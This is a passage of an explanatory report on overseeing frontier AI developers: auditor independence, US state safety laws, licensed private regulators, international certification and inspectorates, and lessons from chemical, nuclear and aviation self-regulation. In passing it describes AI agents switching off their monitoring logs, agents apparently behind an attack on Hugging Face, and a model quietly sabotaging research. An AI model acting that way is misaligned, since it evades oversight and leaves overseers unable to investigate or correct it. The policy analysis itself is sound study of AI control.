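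thezvi also notes that none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which is what an auditor of a common standard would mostly have to do. OpenAI answers that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

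Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays Accenture for this work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide). A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from developers, but it uses the model access and computing credits they provide.

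A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that these arrangements matter a great deal. Many factories there had to submit pollution audits, and each chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 factories over two years. They left about half under the old system. For the others, they assigned auditors at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent teams repeated some of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

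Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%. Many of their readings fell suspiciously just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to pass a factory that should have failed. In response, the factories cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest ones made the largest cuts.

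The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment or central payment would achieve alone. The repeat measurements may explain much of the improvement, because an auditor who lied could expect to be caught. Gujarat's regulator could also punish the worst polluters severely, which helps explain why those factories cleaned up.

AI companies could copy most of this. Developers would pay a levy into a common fund, and a public body would assign the evaluators and have a second team repeat a sample of the tests. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* partly supports this approach, asking governments and industry to set standards for independent evaluators and make sure they have funding.

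The scheme would be harder to run for AI than for chimney smoke. Few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, so a random draw might have only a handful of names in it. Repeat tests would also be less conclusive, because two competent evaluators can disagree in good faith about whether a model is misaligned, whereas a second team can measure smoke from the same chimney with a reliable instrument. They would work best for facts such as whether the logs ran without a gap.

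### What the state laws require

American states have gone furthest in turning company safety frameworks into legal duties. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours for reporting and gives oversight to an office in the state's financial regulator. The maximum fine under the New York law is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

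Neither New York's law nor California's requires an audit. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of laws and proposals up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that both bills once required outside evaluation. New York's original bill included the requirement, but legislators removed it after fierce opposition. California's was added in July 2025 and later removed. Developers in both states now only have to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator.

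Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires annual independent audits from 2028. If companies can choose and pay their auditors, the law could recreate the old system in Gujarat, so the rules on independence may matter more than the duty to be audited. The Decoder reports that Anthropic backed all three laws. CSIS observes that modest proposals close to existing industry practice have tended to pass, while stricter ones have failed. SB 1047, the Californian bill that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, was vetoed in 2024.

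| Law | Outside audit | Deadline for reporting serious incidents |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used one | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency |
| New York, RAISE Act | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used one | 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Every year from 2028 | Not compared here |

Two other Californian bills concern the auditors. AB 1405 would make AI auditors enrol with the state before doing certain audits and let the public report misconduct by them. A register is a modest step, but without one a state has little idea who is issuing certificates. An early version of SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify developers. Certification would have given developers a defence against some lawsuits over injury or damage, and so a reason to seek it. But if the certifier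 was careless, people harmed by the model would bear the cost.

States can also sue without waiting for an auditor. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" at the company. Unlike METR, a court can demand documents and order a remedy, but it will probably do so long after the incidents. The Trump administration also wants Congress to override state AI laws it considers burdensome.

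### Licensed private regulators

SB 813 resembles a scheme that Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They think governments lack the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI, and that companies have no reason to be strict when they regulate themselves. Under the scheme, a government sets a target, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents. It then licenses several private regulators and requires each AI company to buy regulation from one of them. The private regulators compete to find better and cheaper ways of meeting the target, and the government withdraws the licence of any that fails.

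For the rule about logs, the government might require that agents disable their monitoring in fewer than one in 10,000 runs. One private regulator might test the agents, while another might require logging hardware that no agent can reach. This would preserve some of the experimentation that a single compulsory method would end. Unlike the planned industry authority, the private regulators would answer to a public one.

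But the AI company would choose and pay its regulator, as the factories in Gujarat did. Hadfield and Clark rely on the regulator fearing the loss of its licence more than the loss of a client. That threat may be weak in a market this small. If five frontier developers were split evenly among several regulators, one regulator might depend on a single company for all its income.

The scheme also works better for frequent harms than for rare ones. A government can compare regulators' records on car accidents every year, but it can't license regulators by how many of their clients have caused a catastrophe, because a catastrophe would have to happen before the records differed. For loss of control, the government would have to judge the regulators' methods directly, which would require much of the expertise that the scheme was meant to make unnecessary.

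### Certifying countries

A national regulator has little power outside its own country. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify countries instead of companies. It would set minimum standards for oversight and check whether each country had adequate laws and enforced them. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell those countries specialised AI chips.

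This would spare the organisation from inspecting every developer, and governments might accept it more readily than foreign inspectors inside their companies. It also gives countries a reason to join, which voluntary declarations such as the Paris Call don't. But the organisation could check a country's laws far more easily than how well its officials apply them, so a country might pass the check while enforcing its laws leniently against a favoured domestic company.

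Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a country that regulates a product must base its rules on relevant international standards where they exist. It can depart from them if they would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim, such as protecting health or national security. A regulation that follows an international standard is also presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

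An ISO standard for AI agents could therefore spread into national laws without a new treaty. A private standard from three American companies probably couldn't, because the agreement is meant for standards from bodies open to all WTO members. The rule could also work against safety. If ISO published a weak standard, a country that wanted a stricter one might face a complaint, although the complaining country would have to prove that the weak standard was good enough. The agreement covers goods, so it would apply more clearly to a robot than to a chatbot on a foreign server. Because the WTO's appeal body has been unable to hear cases since 2019, a losing country can appeal and leave the dispute unresolved.

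### An inspectorate for AI

Norway's prime minister compared the institution proposed in the Call for Control to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how such a body could grow in steps. It would begin with joint model tests and agreed safeguards, then monitor whether countries applied the safeguards, and finally try out audits and inspections of data centres. Countries without a certified system of regulation would be unable to import the most advanced chips.

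Inspectors would look at chips because training a frontier model takes so many of them. A large data centre is hard to hide, and Belfield notes that for many steps in making AI chips there are only one to three companies in the world. By comparison, each type of sensitive nuclear good under export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A register could list every advanced chip by an identity number and record each change of owner.

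Inspectors could also send a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers too late may be busy with undeclared training, and the inspectors learn nothing about the content of the work. Suppose that a company secretly uses 1% of the chips in a data centre. If inspectors challenge 300 at random, and a busy chip always gives itself away, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

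This works only for chips on the register. It would reveal that somebody was training a model, but not whether the model would switch off its logs. An inspectorate would still need evaluators with access to the model, and governments would find it much harder to grant that access to a rival's nationals. Belfield thinks the institutions may take years or decades to build. His plan also assumes that the most dangerous models will keep needing enormous computing power. He acknowledges that better algorithms or training spread across many sites would weaken the case for it.

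### Non-members, downloads and companies that move

Each of these arrangements has to deal with a country that refuses to take part, a model that anyone can download, and a company that moves abroad to avoid the rules.

| Arrangement | Country that stays out | Downloadable model | Company that moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic law, with or without licensed regulators | Can keep out its companies' products | Can punish a developer within reach | Still applies if the company sells there |
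| Certified countries | Loses exports and perhaps chips | Covers products made with the model, if anyone can tell | Takes on the status of its new home |
| WTO rule | Doesn't oblige a country to regulate AI at all | Probably doesn't apply | Lets importers apply the same rules to its goods |
| Inspectorate with chip controls | Inspectors can't enter, but members can withhold chips | Could find the training run before release | Can follow the chips to any member country |

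A company that moves is the easiest of the three to deal with. New York's law covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates in the state, so moving its head office would achieve little unless it also gave up its New York customers. Moving the computing is slow because a frontier data centre needs a huge power supply as well as chips.

A country that stays out of certification is a problem mainly if it is large. Trade limits could persuade a small country to join if it depends on foreign markets and imported chips. They would be much less effective against the United States or China, which have big domestic markets and their own chip companies, and any ban would also hurt their trading partners. Certification without those two countries could still stop smaller ones from becoming havens for careless developers, but it would not cover most frontier AI development.

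None of these arrangements can do much about a dangerous model once its weights are public. Anterola and colleagues account for this in their harm estimates by multiplying the expected damage by a factor for how people can access the model. The factor is 1 for a public interface and lower for restricted access, but it can exceed 1 for open weights. An auditor would have to finish evaluating an open-weight model before its release, and an authority would need the power to stop the release. SB 53 relies on disclosure and fines and doesn't give California that power.

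## How have shared safety standards worked in other industries?

Chemical companies, nuclear power stations and airlines have operated under shared safety rules for decades. Researchers have measured whether chemical companies that joined a voluntary scheme did better than those that stayed out. Some of the results were unfavorable to the scheme, even though its rules were sensible and its members included many of the industry's biggest firms.

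### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and polls showed that most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. In 1989 the industry's main US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded with Responsible Care, a programme every member had to adopt. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices.

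The codes specified what companies had to do but not how much pollution they could release. One code required companies to keep reducing waste, and King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress every year. A member of the association's board called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for failing to follow the codes.

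King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions data that plants must report to the US Environmental Protection Agency. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's total with the amount they expected from a plant of its size in the same line of business.

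The firms that joined the programme were larger and better known than the rest, and they polluted more than others in their line of business. After 1990 they improved more slowly than non-members. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so anyone who looked only at the members could have mistaken this industry-wide decline for an effect of the programme.

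When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. But that method can be used to measure the effect of membership only in firms that joined or left during the study, and membership grew only from 130 firms to 160. So the study is good evidence that Responsible Care didn't speed up its members' progress, but weaker evidence that it slowed them down.

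### Who chooses to join

Because companies choose whether to join a voluntary scheme, comparing members with non-members can mislead researchers about its effect. The scheme will look harmful if firms that find pollution hard to cut join to get help, since they will lag behind the others whatever the scheme does. It will look effective if firms that were about to clean up anyway join for the publicity. The same problem affects the finding that Frontier Model Forum members scored better on their White House commitments than other AI companies did.

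Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to avoid this problem using data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. They looked for reasons for firms to join that were unrelated to the plant they were measuring. For example, Dow Chemical might join because of political pressure over a plant in New Jersey, which shouldn't directly change what a Dow plant in Louisiana emits. If the Louisiana plant's emissions change anyway, membership is the likely cause.

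Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimate that membership in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety program, raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of that decline. The estimate would be biased if Dow copied cleaner equipment from a plant in New Jersey to one in Louisiana, but that would tend to make membership look better than it was. An earlier version of the study, with fewer plants, mostly found no difference between members and non-members. The exact figure therefore deserves little weight, but neither version found that Responsible Care reduced pollution on average.

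The programme seems to have done better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimate that it prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. When they matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, they found a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which would still save $180 million a year.

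A possible explanation is that an explosion makes the news and hurts every chemical company, while a steady release of toxic chemicals usually doesn't. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. This gives firms much more reason to prevent the failures that people notice than the ones they don't. King and Lenox also warn that a trade association can protect its members by trying to change public opinion instead of fixing the problem.

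AI companies also share a reputation, at least in part, so an industry body might be good at preventing another public break-in like the one at Hugging Face but bad at finding a model that quietly sabotages research inside one company.

King and Lenox thought the programme might need informed outsiders with the power to impose penalties. In 2005 it adopted part of this idea by making outside certification compulsory. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities.

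These results are discouraging for a body like SAFA, which plans to certify auditors and has announced no penalties, though they don't prove that certification did nothing. Companies in Responsible Care hired their own certifiers, who mostly checked management systems. In the Gujarat experiment, where better audits did cut pollution, a central fund paid the auditors, and they measured the smoke itself.

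### The evidence on ISO 14001

ISO 14001 is the environmental counterpart of ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. To earn a certificate, a site must review its environmental practices, give people responsibility for them and plan how to correct problems. The standard sets no limit on pollution. Certified sites face an audit every year, usually by outsiders. In the early years, setting up the system and having it audited cost between $25,000 and more than $100,000 per site.

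Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied 3,709 American facilities subject to clean air laws, 151 of which were certified by the end of 2001. Certified facilities spent 11.4% of their time in breach of the air rules in 2000 and 2001, compared with 12.5% for the others, a difference of only about four days a year. After Potoski and Prakash corrected for the kinds of facility that choose to get certified, the estimated benefit rose to about 25 days.

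Most of the estimated benefit therefore comes from correcting for which facilities chose to join. Facilities with middling records were the most likely to seek a certificate, so the certified group probably started with more problems than the rest. To separate the effect of joining from the reasons for joining, Potoski and Prakash assume that a facility's past emissions affect whether it joins but don't otherwise affect whether it obeys the law. Their reason is that American air rules mostly prescribe equipment and record-keeping, not an amount of pollution. The assumption is plausible but hard to verify. Other statistical models gave them similar results.

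Studies disagree about whether ISO 14001, a shared standard for environmental management, reduces pollution. In *Covenants with weak swords* (2005), Potoski and Prakash found that certified facilities cut their emissions more than uncertified ones. *The impact of ISO 14001 on corporate environmental performance*, a Swedish study covering 12 years, compared 66 firms with an environmental management system to 50 without one and found no significant difference in any of six areas. In *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*, Nemati, Zheng and Hu studied American makers of transport equipment and found that certification reduced on-site toxic releases at the 10% of factories that released the most, but didn't reduce off-site releases. In *Adoption and outcomes of ISO 14001* (2017), Boiral, Guillaumie and colleagues reviewed 94 studies and concluded that results in this literature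 tend to be predictable and optimistic.

ISO 14001 still has a better record than Responsible Care. Potoski and Prakash suspect that its outside audits stop companies from shirking, while its management system catches violations companies commit out of ignorance. They have no direct evidence for this, and the later experience of Responsible Care suggests they may be wrong about the audits.

The law behind the certificate may matter more. Government inspectors were already checking these facilities, and the ones they inspected most often were more likely to get certified. Potoski and Prakash don't claim that ISO 14001 would work if the law were weaker. A management system can help a company notice that it is breaking an air pollution rule, but few laws yet limit how often an AI company's agents may switch off their logs.

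### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Every company that runs a nuclear power station in the United States belongs to it. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies spends around two weeks at each station, watching how people operate and maintain it. INPO then rates the station from 1 (best) to 5.

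The rating has consequences even though INPO keeps it from the public. INPO has disclosed the ratings at private meetings of the industry's chief executives, so executives whose plants did badly knew that their peers had seen the result. The industry's mutual insurer also uses the ratings to help set premiums. And under federal law, a serious accident at one reactor can cost the owner of every other reactor more than $100 million, which gives each company a direct financial interest in the others' safety.

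The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, can shut a station down. King and Lenox report that INPO has twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that one of these cases ended in a shutdown. They quote Joseph Rees, author of a 1994 book about INPO, on the value of having the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". In 1987 the NRC closed the Peach Bottom station in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years, and its scathing report after the shutdown helped force out the owner's top executives.

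Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* gives King's later list of what effective programmes have in common. They discipline members through pressure from outside groups or the threat of regulation, assess compliance clearly and impartially, and have a forum for revising the rules. INPO fits this description well, though there is some doubt about how impartial colleagues can be.

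Rees judged that INPO had greatly reduced the risk of accidents, and American reactors had far fewer emergency shutdowns in later years. But the whole industry joined at once, so researchers can't compare members with non-members, and the NRC tightened its own rules over the same period. INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse station in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, although INPO and the NRC had both been inspecting the station for years.

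Frontier AI has few firms, as nuclear power does. Belfield thinks international rules could focus on 5 to 10 companies. But most American power companies sold electricity in protected regional markets when the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) began, so they had little to lose by teaching each other. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic would see what a direct competitor was building. AI companies also have no duty to pay for each other's accidents, and no American agency licenses frontier models. The suspension of Fable 5 showed that the government can stop a model, but it had to use export controls.

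Joint liability would be the most useful part to copy. If every frontier developer had to help pay for a catastrophe caused by any of them, each would have a reason to demand inspections of the others and to report a dangerous one. Joint liability could also make developers reluctant to admit incidents, so it would work best alongside inspectors with their own access.

### Aviation and nuclear rules between governments

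The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, sets rules for 193 countries. The International Atomic Energy Agency has one system to prevent nuclear accidents and a separate one, called safeguards, to detect countries that divert nuclear material to weapons.

| System | Who writes the rules | Who is bound | What inspectors may see |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO standards | Expert panels draft them, and an elected council of countries adopts them | Member countries, but one that departs from a standard can say so | A country's laws, records and oversight of its airlines |
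| IAEA safety standards | Committees of national experts, with approval from the IAEA | Mainly the IAEA's own projects, unless a country adopts them | Plants and regulators that invite a review |
| IAEA safeguards | Countries negotiate agreements with the IAEA under a treaty | Countries with an agreement | Declared nuclear material and sites, and more under an additional protocol |

ICAO's auditors check governments, much as AI auditors would under the earlier proposal to certify countries. ICAO can't ground an airline, but other countries can act on its findings. In early 2015 it told its members that Thailand had failed to check airlines properly before licensing them, and in March Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. ICAO publicly flagged Thailand in June, and the United States downgraded the country's safety rating in December. Thailand re-examined its airlines,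 and ICAO removed the flag in 2017.

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that an airline passenger's risk of death fell from about one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Better engines, navigation and training explain much of this drop, so nobody can say how much ICAO contributed. But its rules on accident investigation have surely helped, because they require investigators to look for causes instead of blame and to share what they learn with other countries.

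Plane crashes are hard to hide, and flight recorders help to explain them. By contrast, after the attack on Hugging Face ended, OpenAI took a week to establish that its own agents were probably responsible. A misaligned agent might also disable the logs that investigators would need. Aviation engineers have agreed ways to measure danger, such as bending a wing until it breaks, but evaluators have no agreed measure of misalignment. Airlines also learned partly from a long series of crashes, and nobody should want to learn about catastrophic AI risks by letting them happen.

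The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, show the risk of relying on another country's approval. The US aviation regulator had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work, and other countries had largely accepted the result. An AI standard could fail in the same way if many governments accepted one evaluator's verdict without checking how the evaluator reached it.

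The IAEA's safety standards have much less force than ICAO's. In 2007 its experts advised Japan to clarify the roles of its nuclear safety bodies. The main regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and stayed there until after the Fukushima disaster in 2011. Japan was free to ignore the advice, though following it might not have prevented the disaster. An international AI body with only advisory standards would have the same weakness.

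The IAEA's nuclear safeguards are binding, and inspectors enforce them with cameras, seals and samples. Inspectors also have something definite to measure, since the agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as potentially enough for a bomb. Even so, Iraq ran part of a secret weapons programme at Tuwaitha, which inspectors visited regularly, and the world learned the programme's full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then created the additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it.

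Detection worked much better in North Korea, but inspectors depend on other governments to stop the violations they discover. In 1992 the IAEA found from samples that the country's declaration of its plutonium was wrong. North Korea refused a special inspection the next year, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

An AI inspectorate would have a harder job than the IAEA in most respects. It could count chips roughly as the agency counts nuclear material, but a finished model is a file that someone can copy. The nuclear treaty also lets the five countries it recognises as nuclear powers choose which of their sites to open to inspection. A similar exemption for the United States and China would leave out most frontier AI development.

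### Why some countries' firms get the standards they want

A common AI standard would also favour some companies over others. *The New Global Rulers* (2011), by Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli, examines how this happens when private bodies set global rules for products and accounting. They surveyed American and European companies and found that a large home market and technical skill didn't guarantee influence. Companies had the most influence when their national standards system fitted the international one, which let them hear about proposals early and speak through a single national representative.

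European companies had an advantage over American ones in setting product standards at ISO and IEC because most European countries have one main standards body that collects companies' views and keeps them informed about the committees' work. The United States has hundreds of competing organisations, and American companies often learned of a draft too late to change much. In accounting, the United States had a single dominant standard-setter, and Americans had the advantage. The accounting case makes this explanation more convincing because it rules out a general European talent for committee work.

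Büthe and Mattli wrote before frontier AI existed, and today's large AI companies can afford to follow every draft. But Büthe and Mattli's finding suggests that American developers might have less influence in SC 42 than their technological lead would imply, which gives them another reason to prefer an authority of their own. By the same reasoning, China's centrally coordinated standards system could serve its companies well at ISO. A smaller country that wants influence should send its experts while a working group is still drafting, since by the final ballot it can do little more than vote yes or no.
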